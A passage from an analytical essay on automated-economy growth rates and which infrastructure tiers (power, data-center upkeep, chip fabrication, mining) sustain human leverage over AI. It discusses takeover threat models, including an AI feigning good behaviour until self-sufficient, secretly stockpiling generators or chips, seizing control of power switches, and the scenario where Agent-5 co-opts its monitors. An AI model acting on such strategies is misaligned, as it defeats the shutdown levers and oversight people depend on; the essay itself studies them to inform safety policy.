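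Construction delays slow growth because a half-built factory ties up steel and machinery without producing anything. Binder assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. If each new machine in the two-industry economy took six months to install, the doubling time would rise from 16 months to 20, and a two-year delay would raise it to 31. The faster an economy could otherwise grow, the more a given delay slows its growth.

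### Getting there from today's economy

These rates apply to an economy that already makes mostly machines, metals and buildings. Today's economy makes mostly consumer goods and services, so it would start more slowly.

Suppose only 40 of the 160 machines make machines, while 24 generate electricity for them and 96 generate electricity for homes. Of the 40 new machines each year, 16 are replacements, so the total rises by 24, and the economy now grows by only 15% a year. If homes keep getting the same amount of electricity and all the additional machines go to making machines or powering the ones that do, machine-making doubles in 20 months. Electricity generation takes about four years to double, but only two more to double again, because by then most of the electricity goes to machine-making, the part of the economy that is growing.

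Binder finds the same pattern in a model of 71 American industries. Machinery and metals double within months, while electricity takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Electricity is slow because the industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment for each unit of output. If factories ran at emergency levels and new equipment worked immediately, the first doubling would take 2.4 years, but realistic delays raise that to about four. Scrapping houses, shops and offices for their materials would save a few months at most, since people are using most of them and little of what they contain is useful in a factory.

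A tier that AI learns to run early could still be slow to expand. Power, for example, might be among the first tiers to work without people at a few desert sites, but its slow expansion could then limit growth in the other three.

Forethought uses simpler arithmetic to estimate how soon robots could double in number. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings. (Forethought's note gives both figures in billions, which must be a slip but doesn't affect the ratio.) At that rate, they would need about two years to produce as much as they own. Forethought expects better management by AI to shorten this to a year or less.

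Its other calculation starts with a humanoid that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Building new factories, and rushing to build them, would raise the time it takes the number of robots to double to between one and two years. Free AI labor in design and management might bring it back to about one year. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

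Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the manufacturing calculation, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Forethought also gives inconsistent doubling times, on the order of a year in its main text and "on the order of a few years" at the end of its appendix.

Economists expect something much slower. Binder complains that they usually avoid the question by denying that AI will become so capable, but the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to suppose the fastest scenario had come true. Their median forecast was still only 3.5% growth a year, which would double the economy in 20 years. Some pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity after they were widely used. Others thought power plants, data centers and robot factories would take too long to build.

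Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The economists were forecasting GDP, which includes services like haircuts and hospital care, whereas Binder counts physical output and thinks prices would change too much for GDP to mean much. But that can't explain why the economists' doubling time is 20 times as long. Binder's figures are better read as an upper limit on growth in an economy that has already automated everything. The economists were guessing what companies and governments would actually do, and past technologies are better evidence about that than about what robots could do.

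### From doubling times to gaps

Even if AI could already do the work in every tier, a shortage of robots could keep the tiers years apart. A fleet of *R* robots that doubles every *d* years takes *d* × log₂(*S*/*R*) years to grow to *S* robots.

Suppose data centers need 100,000 robots, the power supply 1 million, fabs and their suppliers 5 million, and mines and refineries 10 million. These numbers are invented, and so is the order in which the tiers get their robots. The table shows how long each of the other tiers would wait for its robots after data centers had theirs.

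| Tier | Total robots needed by then | Doubling every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years | Every 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.1 million | 1.7 years | 3.5 years | 7 years | 21 years |
| Chip fabrication | 6.1 million | 3.0 years | 5.9 years | 12 years | 36 years |
| Mining and materials | 16.1 million | 3.7 years | 7.3 years | 15 years | 44 years |

Mining needs the most robots but has the shortest wait after the tier before it, because the fleet is so large by then. The doubling time affects the gaps far more than the number of robots needed does. The whole sequence would fit within Cotra's ten years if the fleet doubled every year, but it would take nearly as long as Lee's median at the recent rate of one doubling every six years. The six-month column matches the recent growth in humanoid output, which may not last.

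### Growth without self-sufficiency

An economy could double every year and still depend completely on people. In Binder's example, people still do one task in 20, so output can grow 20-fold before labor runs short. At one doubling a year, that would take 4.3 years. In the notation for Cotra's thresholds, *Y* would then have grown 20-fold while *M* was still zero.

The fewer tasks people still did, the longer companies could put off automating the rest. If people did one task in 100, output could double 6.6 times before labor ran short, and if they did one in 1,000, it could double ten times. Binder expects companies to have automated the last tasks by the time those tasks limit growth. That seems plausible, but until then companies would have little reason to hurry.

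### One tier at a time, or all at once?

The gaps also depend on whether companies automate the tiers one after another or in parallel. Suppose it takes three years to work out how to run data centers without people, five for power, six for mining and nine for fabs. In the last column, AI doubles the speed of all the remaining work after year three. The figures are again invented.

| Tier | Finished if done one after another | Finished if done in parallel | In parallel, twice as fast after year 3 |
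|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center upkeep | Year 3 | Year 3 | Year 3 |
| Power | Year 8 | Year 5 | Year 4 |
| Mining and materials | Year 14 | Year 6 | Year 4.5 |
| Chip fabrication | Year 23 | Year 9 | Year 6 |

Automating the tiers in parallel cuts the time between the first and the last from 20 years to six, and faster engineering cuts it to three. The slowest tier then determines when AI becomes self-sufficient. That tier is fabs, so saving a year there would bring the date forward by a year, while automating power two years sooner would not change it.

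Companies are already working on every tier at once, from Meta's data-center robots to Rio Tinto's driverless trucks. This supports Cotra's assumption of parallel work, but these companies are mostly automating the easier tasks in each tier. The harder tasks might require the same scarce robots and engineers, which would make progress across the tiers more sequential.

### What could lengthen the gaps

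Chipmaking equipment is slow to build. According to Wiblin, the number of machines that print AI chips is growing by only 20% a year, even during an AI boom. At that rate, it doubles in 3.8 years and grows tenfold in about 13. To keep up with Binder's central case, the stock of equipment would have to grow 2.2-fold every year.

This would limit AI's growth rate more than its ability to survive. To run without people, AI would need to maintain today's lithography machines and eventually replace them, but it wouldn't need more of them.

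Regulation could also cause delays. Binder thinks it will slow automation but can't stop it, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and some government would want the profits. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in a neighboring one. This argument is convincing for robot factories but less so for a closed loop, which needs every tier. A country that welcomed robots might have no copper, and it would still need lithography machines from ASML.

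Cotra's reasons for expecting a deployment lag of at most a couple of years also fit some tiers better than others. She argues that the AI industry is lightly regulated, doesn't deal much with consumers and likes new technology. This describes AI companies and chip designers well. But power companies and mines need permits, and a mistake at a nuclear plant or a tailings dam could kill people who live nearby, so regulators might insist on human staff long after robots could do the work.

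The last tasks in each tier may also be unprofitable to automate, as Lee expects. Robots might quickly take over the first 99% of the work in every tier, while people keep doing the last 1% for decades. The gaps between the tiers would then hardly matter, because AI would still need people in every tier.

An average success rate can hide tasks that AI never completes. Wiblin describes a rule of thumb at METR that when a model's average success rate on a set of software tasks is 50%, it always succeeds at about a third of them, sometimes succeeds at another third, and never succeeds at the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the middle third. If robots follow the same pattern, a tier could look almost automated while a few kinds of repair still needed a person every time. Lee made a similar point about Waymo, whose software handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, but it proved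 very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

The tiers would also have to work together without people, and nobody is likely to test that. A utility might try running one plant with no staff, but it would still buy parts from companies with employees. If some faults appeared only when all four tiers ran without people at the same time, AI might need another year or two to fix them after each tier had passed its own tests.

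### What could shorten them

General-purpose skills are the strongest reason to expect short gaps. In her conversation with Lee, Cotra compared physical work with office work. Programmers first automated narrow tasks such as arithmetic and chess, each with its own method. Then language models learned to code, converse, write essays and answer history questions at about the same time, because developers trained them on a very broad mixture of text. She expects robots to follow the same path, from specialized factory arms and self-driving cars to machines that can do mining, construction and repairs.

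One weakness of the comparison is that language models have improved much faster at some tasks than at others. Wiblin reports that the best predictor of improvement seems to be how quickly and clearly a model gets feedback on whether it is succeeding, which is why coding has advanced so fast. By that standard, data-center upkeep should be relatively easy to learn, because a repaired server passes or fails its tests within hours. In a fab, a bad repair may not show up until the final tests months later. Robots with the same general skills could therefore still master some tiers years before others.

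Cotra suggests that AI companies can take over the work of suppliers that don't automate quickly enough. Google already designs its own AI chips, but it still depends on TSMC to make them. Building a rival to TSMC would be far harder than designing a chip, and buying thousands of suppliers would take years. Paying existing suppliers to automate would be easier.

Wiblin reports that the cost of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by 50% between December 2025 and July 2026, although computing had previously become about 30% cheaper every year. The chip shortage makes extra production extremely valuable, so companies may put more effort into automating fabs than into any other tier. If fabs are the slowest tier to automate, that effort would shorten the longest gap.

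AI could also speed up the engineering. Cotra estimates in Planned Obsolescence that when AI research reaches parity, the equivalent of millions of researchers will be working on AI instead of thousands. Some of them could design better robots or machines that need fewer repairs, but they would still have to wait for factories to build the designs.

Robots should also become cheaper as companies make more of them. Forethought estimates from the history of other industries that the number of robots will double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings. If the first three took a year each, the next three would take six months each, and the three after that would take three months each. In the earlier example, the mines would get their robots 4.8 years after the data centers instead of 7.3.

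Lee would also shorten his forecast if companies began using humanoids for a growing share of their work, because those robots could replace people without anyone having to redesign the job. In that case, he said, automation could reach 100% "after a decade or so". If robots improved quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people still had an essential role.

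## Which tier would end human leverage?

If AI crosses the tiers years apart, people will lose leverage over it in stages. Writers on AI risk disagree about which stage would be decisive. Some of their arguments point to power and upkeep, and others to chips or the full loop. In *AI 2027*, people lose control while AI still depends on them in every tier.

### What makes a threat work

A threat to withhold work or supplies gives people leverage only if the loss would soon do harm, the people making it can act together, and they can endure the consequences of carrying it out.

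The timing is easy to write down. Let *s* be the AI's survival time without the input, *r* the time it needs to find a replacement, and *h* the time people can hold out. Withholding the input can stop the AI only if

*s* < *r* and *s* < *h*.

Suppose technicians walk out of a data center that can run for three months without them. If the operator can hire and train new ones in two months, the strike fails. It also fails if replacements would take a year to find but the strikers run out of savings after two months.

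How easily people can coordinate to cut off an AI's supplies depends partly on how many suppliers there are. Either ASML or the Dutch government could, on its own, stop all new deliveries of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Electricity comes from thousands of sources, so an AI with copies in many places would lose electricity only if every possible supplier refused to provide it. If the AI had copies in ten countries, and each government had an independent 90% chance of shutting down the copies on its territory, the chance that all ten would do so would be about 35%.

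People also have to agree on what they are facing. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played a US National Security Council committee responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was behind the attack emerged as a key need. Governments that couldn't identify the attacker would struggle to agree on whose power to cut.

### Power and upkeep: the fast levers

The argument for power and upkeep is that once AI can run its own power plants and repair its own servers, people have nothing left to withhold that would stop it quickly. Cutting off a site's electricity stops its computers within days, and withdrawing its technicians stops them within weeks or months, but a halt in chip production would take years to threaten existing AI systems.

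Utilities already cut power to large computing sites for ordinary reasons. Hydro-Québec's tariff for cryptocurrency miners lets it reduce their demand to 5% of their recent peak at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Kazakhstan's state electricity provider cut miners off when its grid was under strain. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, think shutting AI down is fairly straightforward if it is only in data centers, but warn that tracking down an escaped AI might be effectively impossible.

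Disconnecting a single site also works much better than a strike by power-station crews, which would cut power to homes and hospitals while the data centers ran on diesel generators. A targeted cut could still do harm if the same building ran hospital or banking software, so officials would need to know in advance what each site was used for.

This argument wrongly treats automation and control as the same thing. If a utility replaced all its workers with robots, the workers would lose their leverage, but the utility's managers could still cut off a data center, and so could a government with authority over the utility. To end that leverage, AI would also have to control the switches that cut the power, or have its own supply. Building a private power plant at a data center transfers the leverage from the utility to the site's operator.

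An AI might also gain control of the switches long before it could repair a turbine. Hackers have already used malware called TRITON to attack the systems that shut industrial plants down safely. A breaker that someone has to open by hand would be harder to sabotage.

Automation therefore concentrates human leverage among fewer people before ending it. A few managers and officials can act faster than thousands of workers, who would first have to organize. But an AI would also have fewer people to deceive or win over.

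### Chips: growth now, survival later

A chip embargo would slow an AI's growth almost at once. If its stock of chips had been doubling every year and 9% of working chips fail each year, then two years after the supply stopped it would have about a fifth of the chips it would otherwise have had. That would matter a great deal to an AI that was competing with other AIs or needed chips for millions of robots, but less to one that could wait.

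Better software could also make up for the missing chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that progress in algorithms cuts the computing needed to train an AI to a given level of capability 3- to 60-fold each year. The computing needed to run an AI may fall more slowly, but if it fell threefold in a year, the surviving chips could run 2.7 times as many copies as before. A halt in chip supply therefore wouldn't necessarily halt growth.

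Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while a cluster of a few GPUs can run it afterward. An embargo is therefore better at preventing the next AI than at stopping one that already exists. Barnett wants governments to keep chip production concentrated in a few places because that makes new chips much easier to track. Only a few companies and governments would need to agree to restrict AI chips, and they could do so without stopping the production of chips for cars and phones.

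In *The Silicon Leash*, dnhkng goes further, arguing that neither side can safely turn on the other because AI will need human-run fabs and people will need help with the mass unemployment that AI causes. The claim about fabs fails if AI can get by on salvaged chips until it learns to make more.

People might also lose their leverage over chips by accident. dnhkng estimates that the industry needs about $300 billion a year in chip spending to keep its fabs open, and that mass unemployment could reduce spending from $656 billion in 2024 to $334 billion by 2035, even with a basic income. These figures are one blogger's rough guesses. AI companies could buy more chips themselves, but many specialized suppliers also depend on carmakers and electronics firms and might close without them. Fab closures would hurt AI too, but people couldn't use them as a threat because they couldn't reopen the fabs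 quickly.

### The full loop: a threat nobody has to carry out

Cotra argues that until AI is self-sufficient, killing everyone would also shut down the AI. This protects against extinction, a much worse outcome than losing control of AI, without anyone having to coordinate or decide anything.

But it protects only the people AI needs, and it wouldn't stop AI from taking control while leaving them alive, as Cotra acknowledges. This protection could also fail early if an AI wrongly believed it could run a fab, or correctly expected to rebuild from salvaged chips.

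*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes how an AI's incentives might change as it came to depend less on people. An AI trying to avoid being shut down could try to dominate people, but it could also gradually move its industry into space, beyond the reach of human-controlled infrastructure. While it still needed people's help with the move, cooperating with them might be the better strategy.

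Human leverage could therefore make an AI that planned to turn on people later behave well for years. In *AI 2027*, the AI that replaces Agent-5 waits unusually long before its betrayal because more power makes success more certain, and people trust it more with every uneventful week. An AI's good behavior while it needs people is weak evidence of how it would behave once it no longer does.

Cotra suggests that an AI trying to take over in the near future would have to move toward self-sufficiency, and that people could watch for signs of this. The signs might include secret purchases of generators or spare chips, although a company expanding normally would buy many of the same things.

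### No tier: losing control while the plug still works

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their own future. They still do the physical work in every tier, and mass production of robots doesn't begin until 2028. They could probably "pull the plug" on Agent-5 if they tried. Officials and OpenBrain have agreed to set up an emergency system to shut down any data center where something suspicious happens.

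In AI 2027, humans never use their leverage to stop the AI. In October, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 despite researchers' warnings. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. By December, Agent-5 is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders, and the AIs monitoring it are either obsolete or on its side.

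The threat of a shutdown still affects Agent-5's behavior. Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup, but that would be risky while people could shut it down, so it gains power through lobbying and favors instead. The threat meets the first condition for leverage, since a shutdown would work at once. It doesn't meet the other two, because the people in charge don't agree that there is a danger and think they would lose the race with China if they paused.

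People could still act, so the loss of control is a prediction about what they will do. Even the people who build the robot factories in 2028 could refuse, but they have little reason to suspect anything.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors say the story would work even if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. That seems too confident. Agent-5 also has to avoid any mistake that would convince officials it was dangerous, and they were close to being convinced in October. A leaked memo had led Congress to issue subpoenas, and a fifth of Americans named AI as the country's most important problem. Two changed votes on the committee would have reversed the result.

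Barnett is somewhat more optimistic about politics. He classifies society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse but the influence of AI companies as reversible. However, he is describing companies that lobby for themselves, and an AI that grew more capable every month might be much harder to dislodge.

Forethought considers physical industry more important. It argues that many routes to an AI takeover depend on AI controlling new infrastructure, so a faster industrial explosion could bring a takeover sooner. If *AI 2027* is right, slowing robot production would do little to keep people in control, but it would still delay when AI could survive without them.

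### When people can't afford to use a lever

People also depend on AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people might keep the power to switch AI off but need it too much to do so. Fallback systems would help by making a shutdown less disruptive.

Suppose a shutdown would certainly work. It is worth doing if

*pH* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that AI would otherwise take control, *H* is the harm that would cause, and *C* is the cost of the shutdown. Imagine a government that values keeping control at ten years of national output. If a shutdown costs 1% of a year's output, it is worth doing when *p* is above 0.1%. If the country has come to rely on AI so heavily that a shutdown costs half a year's output, *p* has to be above 5%.

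Even 5% is a fairly low threshold, but leaders would bear the losses immediately and might never be able to prove that they had prevented anything. Officials who thought the risk was 1% would also disagree with those who thought it was 20%, and the AI might be advising both groups.

Dependence on AI for defense would make it especially hard for a country to act alone. If automated economies doubled every year, as Binder thinks possible, a country that paused for two years would fall behind its rivals by a factor of four. Planned Obsolescence describes a possible future in which, by the time people only get in the way of AI production, every country relies entirely on an automated military, and AI could easily take over if it wanted to.

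Skills could disappear early too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that companies and workers will stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, even before it can. A utility might lose the last people who could run its grid by hand while AI still needed the utility's crews to mend power lines. Each side could then shut the other down, but a long blackout would hurt people, who need electricity to live, much more than an AI with batteries and solar panels.

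Most people have only indirect leverage over AI, through their governments, which can give orders to utilities and chipmakers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens largely because they need taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If AI supplied the revenue and the army, elections might continue, but governments would have less reason to respond to voters. Strikes would have less effect, and there would be no human soldiers to refuse to fire on a crowd. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* adds that AI-powered surveillance could stop people from organizing resistance.

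Oil states offer a partial test of this argument. Binder says rulers who live on oil money can ignore their people, and full automation "could make every state a petrostate." *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI use, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have used oil money to pay for public services and jobs. Those two countries are instead evidence that people can live comfortably with little political power. Norway also has a great deal of oil, but it was a stable democracy before it found any and remains one. Its history gives some support to the advice in *Position* to pass the tax before governments stop needing their citizens.

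All of these changes could happen before robots can run a mine. AI could supply much of a government's revenue by doing office work, which most forecasters expect it to automate first. People could therefore lose political leverage while AI still depended on their labor in all four tiers.

### Force

People could still have leverage through force after AI stopped needing their work or supplies, but they would lose it once AI could defend its sites, hide them, or rebuild them faster than people could destroy them.

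The tiers matter for rebuilding after an attack. Suppose an attack destroys 90% of an automated economy that doubles every year. If the surviving tenth includes every kind of factory, the economy recovers in about 3.3 years. If the attack destroys the only factory that makes lithography machines, and AI can't build another, the damage could be permanent. Until an AI has a closed chip supply, strikes on a few well-chosen targets could harm it more than thousands of strikes on data centers.

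The more widely AI had spread, the more damage people would do to themselves by attacking it. Barnett describes a 2025 RAND report by Vermeer that considers setting off electromagnetic pulses high above the ground to disable electronics, or trying to shut down the global internet. Even those measures might fail, because some data centers have shielding. Attacking data centers in another country could also start a war.

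People could lose the ability to use force against AI before it became self-sufficient, if armies gave it control of their weapons. In *AI 2027*, the American military speeds up its use of Agent-5 in 2028. By late 2029, everyone knows that the AIs could easily overpower humans.

The table compares these levers. The delays assume that nobody has prepared for a cutoff, and an AI with stockpiles could last much longer.

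| Lever | Delay before it threatens AI's survival | Who holds it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a site | Minutes to two days | Utilities, site operators, governments | Power tier, if AI also controls the switches |
| Strike by power workers | About a day for most of the grid, plus up to two days of diesel | Plant crews, grid operators, fuel suppliers | Power tier |
| Withdrawing technicians | Weeks or months | Data-center staff and contractors | Data-center upkeep tier |
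| Stopping chip supply | Years, though growth slows at once | ASML, TSMC, a few governments | Chip fabrication tier, if AI can also get the materials |
| Withholding materials | Months to halt chipmaking, years to threaten existing AI | Mining and refining companies, especially in China | Mining and materials tier |
| Loss of all human work if everyone dies | Days for most sites, perhaps years for a few | Nobody has to act | All four tiers, or enough salvage to rebuild them |
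| Votes, taxes and general strikes | Months or years, by way of governments | Citizens | No single tier: governments stop needing people |
| Force | Minutes to days once an attack begins | Armed forces | No single tier: AI can defend, hide or rebuild its sites, or controls the weapons |
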